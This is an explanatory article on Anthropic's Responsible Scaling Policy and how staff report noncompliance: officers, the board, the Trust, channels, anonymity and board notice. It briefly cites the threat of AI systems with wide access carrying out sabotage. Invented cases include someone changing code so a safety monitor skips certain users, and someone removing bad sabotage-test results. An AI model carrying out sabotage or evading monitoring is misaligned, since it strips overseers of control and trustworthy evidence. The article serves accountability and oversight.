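# How Anthropic staff can report breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy

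## The Responsible Scaling Policy and the people who oversee it

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude family of models. Since September 2023 it has published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from those models. In it, Anthropic promises that staff who think the company is not following the policy can report this, by name or anonymously. By default, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The board of directors receives an update on these reports every quarter.

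"Catastrophic risk" here means harm on the largest scale. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples, and focuses on four dangers. First, a model could help people with only basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. Second, it could help a well-funded team develop new weapons of these kinds by doing the work of the few specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Third, AI systems that people rely on heavily, and that have wide access to sensitive assets, could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. Fourth, AI could automate research, especially on AI itself, so that the other dangers arrive much faster.

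Some parts of the policy bind Anthropic more firmly than others. The company recommends safety measures for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them if other companies do not. It keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for its own safety work. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report, which describes the dangers of its models, the protections around them and the company's reasons for going ahead. The governance section contains most of the accountability measures, including the RSO role, the reporting process and periodic reviews.

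### How the policy has changed

Until February 2026, the RSP tied required safeguards to levels of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 replaced most of those requirements with Risk Reports, in which the company makes its own case about risk, and with public goals on which it grades itself.

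When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company might be unable to put the safeguards for the most capable models in place alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, predicted that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people and pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy.

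The dates below come from the public log that Anthropic (2026) keeps and from the changelog in version 3.4.

| Version | In effect from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | New capability thresholds, more flexible safeguards, wider duties for the RSO |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Further thresholds for weapons development and AI research |
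| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Sophisticated insiders no longer in the scope of one security standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite around Risk Reports and public goals |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | New powers over external review for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
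| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Smaller guaranteed readership for unredacted Risk Reports |

### What counts as noncompliance

Anthropic wrote the policy for itself, and nobody outside the company has the job of enforcing it. Outsiders see what Anthropic publishes, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, noted that the Roadmap and the Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting. If a team skipped an approval or left an awkward finding out of a report, its colleagues would probably be the first, and perhaps the only, people to know.

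In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and found a few departures from the letter of the policy, including a round of evaluations that finished three days late. It judged the risk minimal in every case but concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance. The current policy provides for regular internal reviews and, about once a year, a third-party review of whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. Staff can report a problem between those reviews, or one that no reviewer thought to look for.

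The policy explicitly relies on employees in one place. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Employees who have read the full report can object if they think the public version omits such information. Version 3.4 narrowed this group. Unredacted reports previously had to go to all staff with regular clearance, but now they must go to at least 200 employees, and all staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version. Anthropic attributed the change to the sensitivity of some of the material and the company's growth. Fewer people may now be able to compare the public report with the complete one.

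The RSP uses the word "noncompliance" without defining it. In most cases, the word can be read in its ordinary sense, to mean that Anthropic has failed to do something the version in force requires. A decision can be unwise, or even dangerous, without being noncompliant.

If Anthropic goes seven months without publishing a Risk Report, it is out of compliance even if every model it runs is harmless, because the policy sets a limit of six months. Now suppose the report appears on time, acknowledges a serious danger and concludes that the benefits of releasing the model justify the risk. The CEO and the RSO approve the report, and the release goes ahead. An employee who ran the evaluations may think this reckless, but that disagreement does not make the decision a breach, because version 3.4 leaves the final judgment to those two officers.

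If the case for releasing a model relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make the danger unavoidable anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve the Risk Report. Releasing the model without their approval would be noncompliance. An employee who doubts a decision therefore has to ask who approved it and on what grounds, as well as whether it was right.

The public goals in the Roadmap are not hard commitments. One of them was to build an internal method of finding ways around the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outside participants in its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a target date of January 1, 2027 and met the goal on October 6, 2026. Missing the date would not itself have breached the RSP, but leaving the failure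 out of the next Risk Report would have.

When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must now either follow that description or track and report noteworthy departures from it. An employee who discovers that the company has weakened a safeguard without recording the change has found a possible breach. If Anthropic is recording the change and intends to disclose it, the employee has a much weaker case, although the policy also calls for a "strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from adding significantly to the risk.

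Some of the heaviest duties that remain are conditional. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lapses if the company stops believing that it has a significant lead. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a condition holds. Several other duties begin only once the company "determines" something about a model, so as written, they do not arise when an employee is certain that a model has crossed the line but Anthropic has not agreed. Some conditional provisions may already apply. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of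 a Financial Times report, says Anthropic activated part of the RSP in November 2026. This is thin evidence and does not establish which duties now apply.

The RSP is also separate from the public documents, including the Frontier Compliance Framework, that Anthropic writes to meet legal requirements. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU AI Act call for developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 also attaches specific thresholds to terms that the RSP uses in their plain meaning. A breach of the RSP is therefore not necessarily a breach of the law, though a single event could be both.

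The separation matters more if the legal documents require less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, lists complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin calls the compliance framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal deployment, meaning the use of models inside the company before or without a public release. The RSP does have such provisions. For example, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks of sabotage or automated research well beyond those of any model it has already analysed in public. If Calvin is right about the framework, staff might be able to report a failure to publish that analysis only through the RSP's own channels.

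### The officers, the board and the Trust

Responsibility for the policy falls first on the RSO. Section 4(1) of version 3.4 gives the office six duties, and leaves room for others:

1. proposing updates to the policy as needed;
2. approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the company's risk assessments;
3. reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
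4. overseeing the policy's implementation, including the allocation of sufficient resources;
5. receiving and addressing reports of potential noncompliance;
6. making judgment calls on how to interpret and apply the policy.

These duties can conflict, because the same person can approve a deployment, decide what the policy means, and then receive a complaint that the deployment violated the policy. Anthropic therefore lets staff send reports to other recipients, including a board member when the report concerns the RSO's own conduct.

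Sam McCandlish was the first Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Jared Kaplan succeeded him in October 2024, when Anthropic released version 2.0 of the policy. It is less clear who holds the role now. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO*, from October 2026, describes Kaplan as chief science officer and does not mention the RSO role, but that is not evidence that he has left it.

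Both men are among the company's seven co-founders, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each as holding more than 240 million shares as of September 30, 2026. External reviewers of Risk Reports, by contrast, may have no financial interest in Anthropic. A founder probably has the standing to stop a launch when a junior compliance officer could not, but he also has a great deal to lose if the launch does not happen.

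The chief executive is Dario Amodei, another co-founder. He and the RSO jointly approve each Risk Report, decide whether the company's plans for a model can proceed, and propose changes to the RSP. His sister Daniela Amodei is President and chairs the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its planned sale of shares to the public. The RSP gives the President no separate duties, but the board she chairs receives the quarterly updates.

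The board of directors governs the company as a whole. Under the RSP, it must approve any change to the policy after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. These procedural requirements limit the company's freedom to escape a rule by rewriting it, but a majority of directors can still loosen a requirement before anyone has broken it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story about the filing, names Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings as lead independent director. It also lists the members of the board's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

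The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT, or the Trust) is a separate body, which Anthropic designed for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which legally requires its directors to weigh the public interest alongside stockholders' interests. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form lets directors consider the public but does not make them answerable to it, and that the company created the Trust to supply that accountability.

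The Trust's main power is to elect and remove certain directors, which it can do because it holds Class T stock, a special class that carries no right to profits. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original plan, under which the trustees would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. In the structure Anthropic set out for the share sale, directors elected by the Trust make up a majority of the board. The RSP also gives the trustees a right to regular briefings and a say over external review, but they do not run the company from day to day.

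The Trust's independence has limits. After the sale, a company owned by the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the Trust. If that is right, the Trust, which has more power over Anthropic's board than any other outside body, still depends on the people it oversees choosing not to overrule it. Those people include both known holders of the RSO's office.

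## How a report of noncompliance is made and investigated

Two documents govern how Anthropic's staff report a breach. Clause 4(4) of the RSP contains the company's short public promise about reporting, and the RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy (the "reporting policy") sets out the channels and the procedure.

### The reporting clause, from version 1.0 to version 3.4

By 2024, while version 1.0 of the RSP was still in force, Anthropic had set up a channel for staff to contact the RSO anonymously. The changelog lists no change to reporting in versions 2.1 or 2.2, so the reporting clause in version 2.2 probably dates from version 2.0, in October 2024.

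In that clause, Anthropic promised a process for staff to report anonymously to the RSO. It also promised to write a reporting policy that would protect staff who made reports and allow reports about the RSO's conduct to go to one or more directors. The company would track and investigate every potential breach, whether or not staff had reported it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, the February 2026 rewrite, added a new clause on reporting noncompliance. Anthropic has not changed the wording since, but renumbered the clause from 4(3) to 4(4) after adding another on briefing the Trust. Staff may now report by name or anonymously. They must have a choice of recipients, including the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. Anthropic must investigate promptly, document the report and its findings, and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action"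 if the report proves correct. If the report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

Most of these changes help staff. Someone who distrusts the RSO can now report to someone else without having to accuse the RSO of anything. Anthropic must also now record its findings even when it rejects a report, whereas version 2.2 called for documentation only for substantiated reports.

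The rewrite also narrowed two promises. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to investigate potential breaches that it "otherwise identified", so a remark in a meeting could lead to an investigation. Clause 4(4) now requires an investigation only when the company receives a report. Anthropic must still review its compliance regularly, and it may well look into problems that nobody has formally reported. The company had also said that it would periodically publish information about internal reports of noncompliance. Now it says only that it "may" give public notice of a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

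### The two versions of the reporting policy

AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, analyzed the December 2025 version of the reporting policy. According to AIWI, staff could report anonymously through a tool from NAVEX, a company that supplies compliance hotlines, and the reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO).

Anthropic revised the policy two months later. According to its public log, the revision adds reporting channels, gives employees a way to ask informally about possible violations, and aligns the policy with version 3.0 of the RSP.

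| | December 2025 | February 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | An anonymous reporting tool from NAVEX, as AIWI describes it | Email or a third-party hotline, with informal conversations as a separate option |
| Who sorts reports | The RSO received them | The Integrity & Compliance team, which also runs the hotline and tracks reports to closure |
| Who investigates | The RSO, whose duties included "receiving and addressing" reports | The RSO by default, with other recipients available |
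| Duty to investigate, under the RSP in force | Any potential breach, reported or otherwise identified | Any report, "promptly" |
| Where reports about the RSO go | The President | A choice of leaders, whose names Anthropic has redacted; at least one must sit on the board |

Both versions of the RSP require Anthropic to investigate every report but give it a great deal of discretion over how. The RSP sets no deadline beyond "promptly", no standard of proof and no minimum amount of work. An investigator who reads a report, asks one colleague about it and closes the file the same afternoon has arguably done what clause 4(4) requires. Tracking by the Integrity & Compliance team may help, because a second group can at least see that a report arrived and how long it stayed open.

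Under the old rule, reports about the RSO went only to Daniela Amodei, the President. She also sits on the board, so the arrangement could meet the requirement in version 2.2 for a route to a director. But she is the chief executive's sister and a co-founder, like both known holders of the RSO role. An employee who thought her too close to either RSO had no other named recipient for a complaint about him, whereas the revised policy offers a choice of recipients.

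Anthropic must publish a new RSP by the day it takes effect, but this rule does not cover the reporting policy. The company released its February revision of the reporting policy internally at least three weeks before posting the text on March 24. During those weeks, outsiders who looked up the procedure would have found the December version.

### A report from start to finish

In this invented case, an engineer at Anthropic works on a new model that colleagues already use for research inside the company. On August 1, 2026, she and three others agree at a meeting that the model could pose far greater risks of sabotage than any model whose risks the company has analysed in public. Under section 3.1 of version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic must publish an analysis of such a model within 30 days of "determining" that it fits this description. On September 7, 37 days after the meeting, she searches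 the company's Risk Reports and its system cards (the documents it publishes about individual models) and finds no such analysis.

To show a breach, the staff member needs to establish that staff were using the model internally, that Anthropic had made the determination, that more than 30 days had passed, and that no analysis was public. Anyone can check the last of these online. The determination is harder to establish because the RSP does not say who makes it or what form it takes. Four people agreeing in a meeting might be enough, but if only a signed memo from the RSO counts, the 30 days may not have begun.

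She also has to use the right version of the policy. Under version 3.0, from February, Anthropic had to publish a discussion of an internal model if it could pose significant risks beyond those of the company's public models. Under version 3.4, from July, the comparison is with every model whose risks the company has already analysed in public, including internal ones. Suppose Anthropic published an analysis of one powerful internal model in June, and the engineer's model is no more dangerous than that one. Version 3.0 would have required a discussion of the engineer's model, but version 3.4 does not, so a report that relied on the older wording would fail.

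#### The informal conversation

Before filing anything, the engineer asks a senior leader whether she has misunderstood. He tells her that the group had reached only a preliminary view and that the analysis is coming.

Under the February revision, this is informal outreach and does not count as a report. It does not start an investigation under the reporting procedure, and clause 4(4) does not require anyone to write it down. Anthropic also does not have to include it in its quarterly updates to the board on reports. She may leave the meeting wrongly believing that she has reported a breach, and the matter can end there without anyone having broken the reporting rules.

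The informal route is still useful for employees who are unsure whether a rule applies. They might otherwise keep quiet, because a formal accusation feels like too large a step for a question. For example, the leader might show the engineer that the analysis was in a system card she had missed. Many suspected breaches of a long and frequently revised policy are probably misunderstandings like this, which a short conversation can settle.

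However, the reporting policy also requires managers to escalate concerns immediately, and most senior leaders manage people. If this duty applies to the leader in the engineer's case, he must pass her concern on even though she has only asked a question, which makes the informal route much less informal than it looks. If it does not, then oddly, her own manager would have to escalate the same concern immediately, but a senior leader with more power to act on it would not.

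It seems sensible to reconcile the two rules by treating a question ("does this rule apply?") as informal outreach and an allegation ("we have broken this rule") as a concern that a manager must escalate. But people often phrase allegations as questions when they speak to someone senior. The engineer can remove the doubt by asking the leader whether he will escalate the matter, or by filing a report herself.

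#### Filing and investigation

Two weeks later there is still no analysis, so the employee files a formal report. She can send it by email, which reveals her name, or use the hotline, which lets her withhold her name. Anthropic has a duty to investigate the report either way.

A useful report would give the meeting date, the section of the RSP, the group's conclusion and where she looked for the analysis. The Integrity & Compliance team sorts the report and starts tracking it. By default, the RSO then has to find out what happened. He might compare the meeting notes with the date staff began using the model, ask the other participants what they thought they had decided, and check whether anyone had started writing the analysis.

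If he agrees with her, the report is substantiated, and the obvious correction would be to publish the missing analysis. A proportional response might also include a better way to track these deadlines, if this one was missed because nobody was tracking it. If he instead concludes that the meeting made no determination, Anthropic must still document the report and that finding. In both cases the board should learn of the report in a quarterly update, and sooner if it is substantiated and involves a material safety risk.

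In clause 4(4), Anthropic does not promise to tell the engineer the result or to offer her an appeal. She may be able to infer the outcome if an analysis appears on the website. If none does, she cannot easily tell a careful investigation that did not confirm her report from a careless one. The clause does not prevent her from sending the same report to another recipient, who may give weight to the first finding.

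### What anonymity covers

Anthropic guarantees anonymity only for reports made through the hotline tool, where the recipient does not receive the reporter's name. Someone who emails the RSO or speaks to a director has to rely on confidentiality instead, because the recipient knows her name and could reveal it by accident.

The tool also carries anonymous messages in both directions. An investigator can ask the engineer which meeting she means, and she can reply without identifying herself. This is important for technical complaints, because with only a one-way note such as "we have missed a deadline under section 3.1", an investigator might not be able to tell which model it concerns and would then have little choice but to close the case.

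However, no tool can prevent the contents of a report from identifying the reporter. In the engineer's case, four people attended the meeting on August 1. If her report describes the group's conclusion, an investigator who knows nothing else has a one in four chance of guessing who wrote it. The chance rises to one in three if one of the four was responsible for publishing the analysis, since he is unlikely to report himself. The senior leader she spoke to earlier will probably know at once that the report came from her if he sees it or hears about it.

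Another example is an undisclosed redaction. Anthropic must disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version of a Risk Report. An employee might compare the public text with the unredacted one and find that a paragraph about a failed safeguard was removed without notice. At least 200 employees should have received the unredacted report, and any of them could have made the same comparison, so a random guess at who reported the breach would have at most a one in 200 chance of being right.

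The larger group also protects her for longer as details come out. Suppose each clue, such as her office or field of work, rules out half of the remaining people. Identifying her would take two clues in a group of four and about eight in a group of 200. But if she includes a single detail from a meeting of four people, the number of possible authors falls from 200 to four.

Strong evidence therefore tends to make a reporter easier to identify. The engineer could protect herself by writing only that a certain model seems to lack a required analysis, which many colleagues could have noticed. But whether there was a breach depends on the date of the determination, and only four people know that date. Each answer she gives through the two-way messages may strengthen her case but also reduce the number of people who could have sent the report. She can refuse to answer, but the investigator may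 then find the report unsubstantiated.

Version 3.4 somewhat reduced this protection by narrowing the guaranteed readership of unredacted Risk Reports. A group of 200 is still large, but if a complaint draws on material missing from the minimally redacted version, fewer people could now have written it.

The February revision lets an employee discuss a possible concern privately with a leader or report it anonymously. After a private conversation, though, the leader may guess who made an anonymous report. An employee who cares most about staying anonymous would therefore do better to go straight to the hotline.

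### Reports without code or technical details

Staff are not allowed to include sensitive code or protected technical details in a report, because the hotline belongs to an outside company and a file explaining how to defeat one of Anthropic's safeguards would be valuable to an attacker. The people who sort reports may also lack clearance for the most sensitive material.

The rule would barely hinder the engineer, because dates and section numbers are enough to support her report. It would hinder a report about a weakened safeguard much more. An employee might find that somebody has changed a few lines of code so that a monitoring system skips certain internal users, while the latest Risk Report describes the system as covering everyone. The changed lines would be the best evidence, but he could not attach them. He could describe the problem in general terms and perhaps say where to look,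 if the location is not itself protected.

The investigator then has to find the code himself. He may need help from the team that wrote it, but asking would alert the team to the complaint. If the team restores the missing lines before he arrives, he must reconstruct the change from old records. An investigator who cannot read the code will also have to rely on an expert's account of what it does, and the available experts may work for the same managers as the people under investigation.

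Anthropic could reduce this drawback by giving reporters a secure place inside the company to deposit technical evidence after they file a report. An anonymous reporter could still be identified, because opening or copying a restricted file usually leaves a record of who did it.

### The RSO's conflict of roles

The main objection to the system is that the RSO's duties conflict. He approves deployments and interprets the policy, so an employee who reports a breach to him is sometimes asking him to find fault with his own work.

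The objection is weak for routine failures, where the RSO may be the best person in the company to receive the report. If a team misses a deadline because nobody wrote it down, he has no reason to hide the mistake. He can also fix it, because he oversees the policy's implementation and can make sure it gets enough resources. An outside investigator would have to learn how the company works and then still ask him to make the change.

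It has much more force when the alleged breach is something the RSO approved. Suppose he signed off on a release without the consent of the board and the Trust because he did not think the case for it relied heavily on the risks of competitors' models, but an employee disagrees. To uphold the complaint, the RSO would have to conclude that he went ahead without an approval he needed. Even a fair-minded person would find it hard to reconsider that question with an open mind.

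Anthropic's first safeguard is the choice of recipient. At least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) must be available to receive complaints, so an employee need not complain about a release to the RSO who approved it. But that executive may still have a stake in the release. Someone who answers to the chief executive, for instance, may be reluctant to challenge an approval that the chief executive also signed.

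The Integrity & Compliance team is a second safeguard. Because it sorts reports and tracks them to closure, the RSO cannot drop a hotline report unnoticed. The team can also notice when a complaint about a release is really about the RSO. This is a clear improvement on December's process, in which reports went directly to the RSO. However, the RSP itself gives the team no role. The team's powers come from the reporting policy, which is not mentioned in the RSP's rule that the board must approve changes.

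The third safeguard applies only when a report "concerns the conduct of the RSO", in which case one recipient must be a director. Whether it applies can therefore depend on how the reporter describes the problem. In the invented case, the engineer's report would follow the ordinary route if she wrote that a team had failed to publish an analysis, but it would have to go to a director if she wrote that the RSO had wrongly decided that no analysis was due. Both descriptions could fit the same facts, and she may not know who made the decision. It would be safest to treat a report as concerning the RSO whenever he approved the act in question, but clause 4(4) does not explicitly require this.

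Even if a well-placed director investigates, the RSO still interprets the policy. In version 2.2, Anthropic said that it would follow the judgment of the RSO or the chief executive wherever the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, and would try to clarify the text in the next update. The current version keeps the RSO's power to make "judgment calls" on interpretation but drops the promise to clarify. If the RSO has already ruled that a meeting of four people is not a determination, an investigator might have to accept this and find no breach, or might instead treat the ruling as part of the conduct under investigation. The RSP does not specify which approach is correct.

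This kind of dispute has arisen before. In its 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that it had replaced some tests of its models' autonomy without first amending the policy, as one reading of the policy required. It called the provision ambiguous and rewrote it. That was probably reasonable in a case with little risk, but in a serious case the same approach would let the company settle a complaint by declaring the rule unclear.

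A Risk Report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Trust judges that it is. An employee who thinks too much has been removed from the public version therefore has a good reason to get the concern to a director, who can ask the board to reach its own view.

#### What the redactions hide

How well these safeguards work depends on who the other recipients are, and Anthropic has redacted their names from the public version of the reporting policy. Employees presumably have the names, since they need them to choose a recipient. Outsiders cannot tell whether the executive who does not report to the RSO helps decide on releases. The RSP would allow the required board member to be either an independent director or an executive who also sits on the board, such as the President, and outsiders cannot tell which it is.

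Anthropic may have good reasons for the redactions. A published list could attract lobbying or harassment, and the people on it will change. But the company could answer most of these questions without naming anyone, by stating how many recipients are directors, how many work for Anthropic and how many take part in deployment decisions. Until it does, readers have to trust that at least one recipient is independent of the decisions that staff are likely to report.

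### Contractors and excluded concerns

In the RSP, Anthropic promises its staff a reporting process but does not define "staff". The next clause, on non-disparagement agreements, refers to employees, candidates and former employees. Neither clause mentions contractors, although the policy elsewhere recommends that developers restrict what employees and contractors can do with the most capable models. A contractor can therefore have enough access to a model to count as a security risk without having a clear right to report under clause 4(4).

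The December reporting policy may have covered more people. AIWI noted that Anthropic wrote it for employees and board members, but that its definition of covered persons appeared to include research partners and organisations that evaluate models. Including them would be valuable because an outside evaluator may be among the first to see that a test does not match its published description. AIWI was cautious about this reading, so a contractor would be wise to get written confirmation before relying on it.

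People outside the company have other channels. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* lists a public form for reporting security flaws, rewards for finding vulnerabilities through the HackerOne platform, and an email address where users can report safety problems and ways around a model's safeguards. These channels are meant for defects in Anthropic's products and systems. Someone who learned that the company had skipped a required approval could write to that email address, but the RSP does not clearly require anyone to treat the message as a report of noncompliance.

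The reporting policy also excludes much of what people usually call whistleblowing. AIWI stressed that the December version was explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. It did not cover misconduct unrelated to the RSP, or every violation of law. Anthropic said that other policies, which were not public at the time, covered those. An employee who discovers accounting fraud needs to use one of those other policies, and someone who thinks a single event broke both the RSP and a law may have to report it twice.

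The reporting policy also does not cover a reckless decision that the RSP permits. In a footnote to version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic promised separate ways for staff to raise any issue related to the RSP, including the overall level of risk from its models. The current governance section contains no equivalent. Staff can still raise concerns when Anthropic drafts a Risk Report, because it must seek "comprehensive internal feedback" and later share that feedback with the board and the Trust. An employee who thinks a release is too dangerous can say so then, and the objection should reach the directors without anyone having to allege a breach. But this chance comes only when a Risk Report is due, and the RSP does not guarantee that Anthropic will ask every member of staff for comments.

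## What reaches the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic updates its directors every quarter on all reports of noncompliance, and notifies them promptly when a report proves correct and serious. It does not promise the same to the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They may still learn of a breach, but only indirectly, for instance from a director or from staff criticism of a Risk Report.

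### Quarterly updates to the board

Version 2.2 of the RSP required the RSO to update the board regularly on substantial cases of noncompliance and on overall trends. Anthropic promised the board "periodic updates" in its December 2025 reporting policy. Neither document set an interval, and version 2.2 left the RSO to decide which cases were substantial enough to mention, even if he had approved the decision in dispute.

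Clause 4(4) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to give the board quarterly updates on reports of potential noncompliance, "whether substantiated or not". California law sets the same interval for some internal disclosures. Under the policy's wording, the updates should cover reports that the investigator rejected and, on a natural reading, reports still under investigation. This is a real improvement, because directors who hear only about confirmed breaches cannot notice when an investigator repeatedly rejects complaints about the same team.

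Anthropic does not promise any particular level of detail, however. An update might describe each complaint and the evidence for and against it, or consist of one sentence, such as "Staff filed four reports this quarter, and we substantiated one." Both would arguably satisfy the clause, but directors would learn almost nothing about the quality of the investigations from the one-sentence version.

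Clause 4(4) also leaves open who prepares the update, which probably matters more than whether it comes every three months or every four. The Integrity & Compliance team could compile it from its own records, which would give directors a count of reports that did not depend on the RSO. If the RSO writes it, he again controls how the board learns of complaints about his own decisions.

### The test for prompt notice

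A report that arrives just after one quarterly update may not be included until the next, about three months later, and a model could go from internal testing to public release in that time. Anthropic must therefore notify the board promptly if it determines that a report both is substantiated and involves a material safety risk.

The company does not say who applies this test. Whoever investigated the report, by default the RSO, will presumably decide whether it is substantiated. The RSP does not define "material safety risk", and the RSO decides how to interpret the policy, so he may well decide that point too. If the report concerns his own conduct, at least one director must receive it, so one member of the board can know about it from the start, though the full board may still have to wait.

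Three invented reports show how the test works.

Suppose Anthropic determines that an internal model needs a published risk analysis within 30 days, but publishes it on day 33. An employee reports the delay, and the dates confirm the breach. Because the analysis describes no danger that calls for new safeguards, the breach is minor and creates no material safety risk. The directors can read about it in the next quarterly update.

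Anthropic has no duty to tell the board about an unsubstantiated allegation before the next quarterly update, even if the allegation is serious. For example, an employee might report through the hotline that a colleague removed the worst results of a sabotage test before the rest went into a Risk Report. If the colleague denies it and the original logs no longer exist, the investigator may be unable to tell who is right. If the allegation is true, the chief executive and the RSO approved the Risk Report on false evidence.

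The latest Risk Report described filters against biological weapons requests, but a group of customers used a model without them for six weeks. Access records confirm this, and nobody had recorded the change. Because the breach is serious and proven, Anthropic must notify the board promptly, and it may tell the public.

The test works well for the late analysis and the missing filters, but badly for the altered results. Most directors would surely rather hear at once about a one-in-three chance that safety evidence is false than about a certainty that a document came out three days late. Clause 4(4) doesn't require prompt notice of either. It also creates an incentive to keep investigations open, because the duty to notify the board does not arise until they close.

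One can reasonably argue for waiting, because sending every grave accusation straight to the board would expose the accused before anyone had checked the facts, and directors who received many false alarms might start to ignore them. Anthropic is also free to tell the board sooner than it must. But a short initial check for credibility would protect the accused from the wildest claims without making the directors wait for proof.

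#### Public notice

Even when a report meets both conditions, Anthropic promises only that it "may" inform the public. It could have promised to publish a notice after fixing the problem. An announcement while the filters were still missing would tell attackers where to look, and the details might identify the employee who reported the problem, but Anthropic could delay the notice or leave those details out.

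The rules on Risk Reports partly fill this gap, because Anthropic must report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, even temporary ones. Six weeks without the promised filters should qualify, so some account of the lapse should appear within about six months. Anthropic might describe it as a change in practice without mentioning that an employee had reported a breach. It could also redact the details, as long as it disclosed the redaction. A skipped approval involves no change to a safeguard, so it might never become public.

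### What the Trust receives

Under clause 4(2), Anthropic must regularly brief the Trust on plans and developments related to its Risk Reports, including model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses. The company made these briefings a formal requirement in version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026. In clause 4(4), which covers noncompliance, Anthropic promises updates and prompt notice to the board but does not mention the Trust.

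Some breaches would probably come up in the briefings anyway. Anthropic could hardly give the trustees an honest account of its safeguards while leaving out six weeks without filters. But it could comply with section 4 without telling them that staff had filed any reports.

The RSP also does not give staff a right to report to a trustee. One of the recipients whose names Anthropic has redacted could in principle be a trustee, but clause 4(4) does not require it.

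#### Internal feedback on Risk Reports

Employees have one written route by which their criticism should reach the trustees. After the company's experts draft a Risk Report, Anthropic must ask for internal feedback on it, especially on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. The chief executive and the RSO receive the feedback with the draft. Once they approve the report, they must promptly send it, their decisions and the feedback to the board and the Trust.

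The employee who suspects that someone altered the sabotage results could use this route. She might write that the figures in the draft are better than those she remembers from the test, and ask for the original data. She does not need proof, and the trustees can read her concern even if nobody has found it substantiated. This may be a better way to reach them than a formal report when the dispute is about evidence.

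The feedback route has several drawbacks, though. Anthropic promises anonymity for noncompliance reports but not for feedback. The RSP does not clearly require the two officers to pass on each comment in full, so they might send a summary that softens an employee's point. In the ordinary process, the trustees receive the feedback only after the officers have decided, when the model may already be in use. And a complaint that somebody skipped an approval may look out of place among comments on test design, because it isn't about the report's methods.

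#### External review and approval

Since version 3.2, the Trust has also been able to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report. Anthropic must then carry out the review, publicly or privately. It must consult the board about the choice of reviewers and get the Trust's approval for them. If a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold, the Trust can also trigger a review by judging that the report is significantly redacted.

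Reviewers see the whole report, except for anything Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. In the standard process, they receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them for public comments within 30 days. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including concerns about the company's conduct during the review.

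This is probably the Trust's best tool for checking a technical claim. If the trustees read the employee's comment about the sabotage results, they could request a review of that part of the report and refuse any reviewer they considered too close to the company. But reviewers assess the report's reasoning and evidence, and Anthropic does not have to show them complaints from staff. The trustees also have to suspect a problem before they know to request a review.

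The Trust can also veto a Risk Report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers of competitors' models. Trustees who have read serious criticism from staff could then refuse approval. However, the RSP does not specify who decides how heavily the case relies on that argument, and the chief executive and the RSO will usually judge this first.

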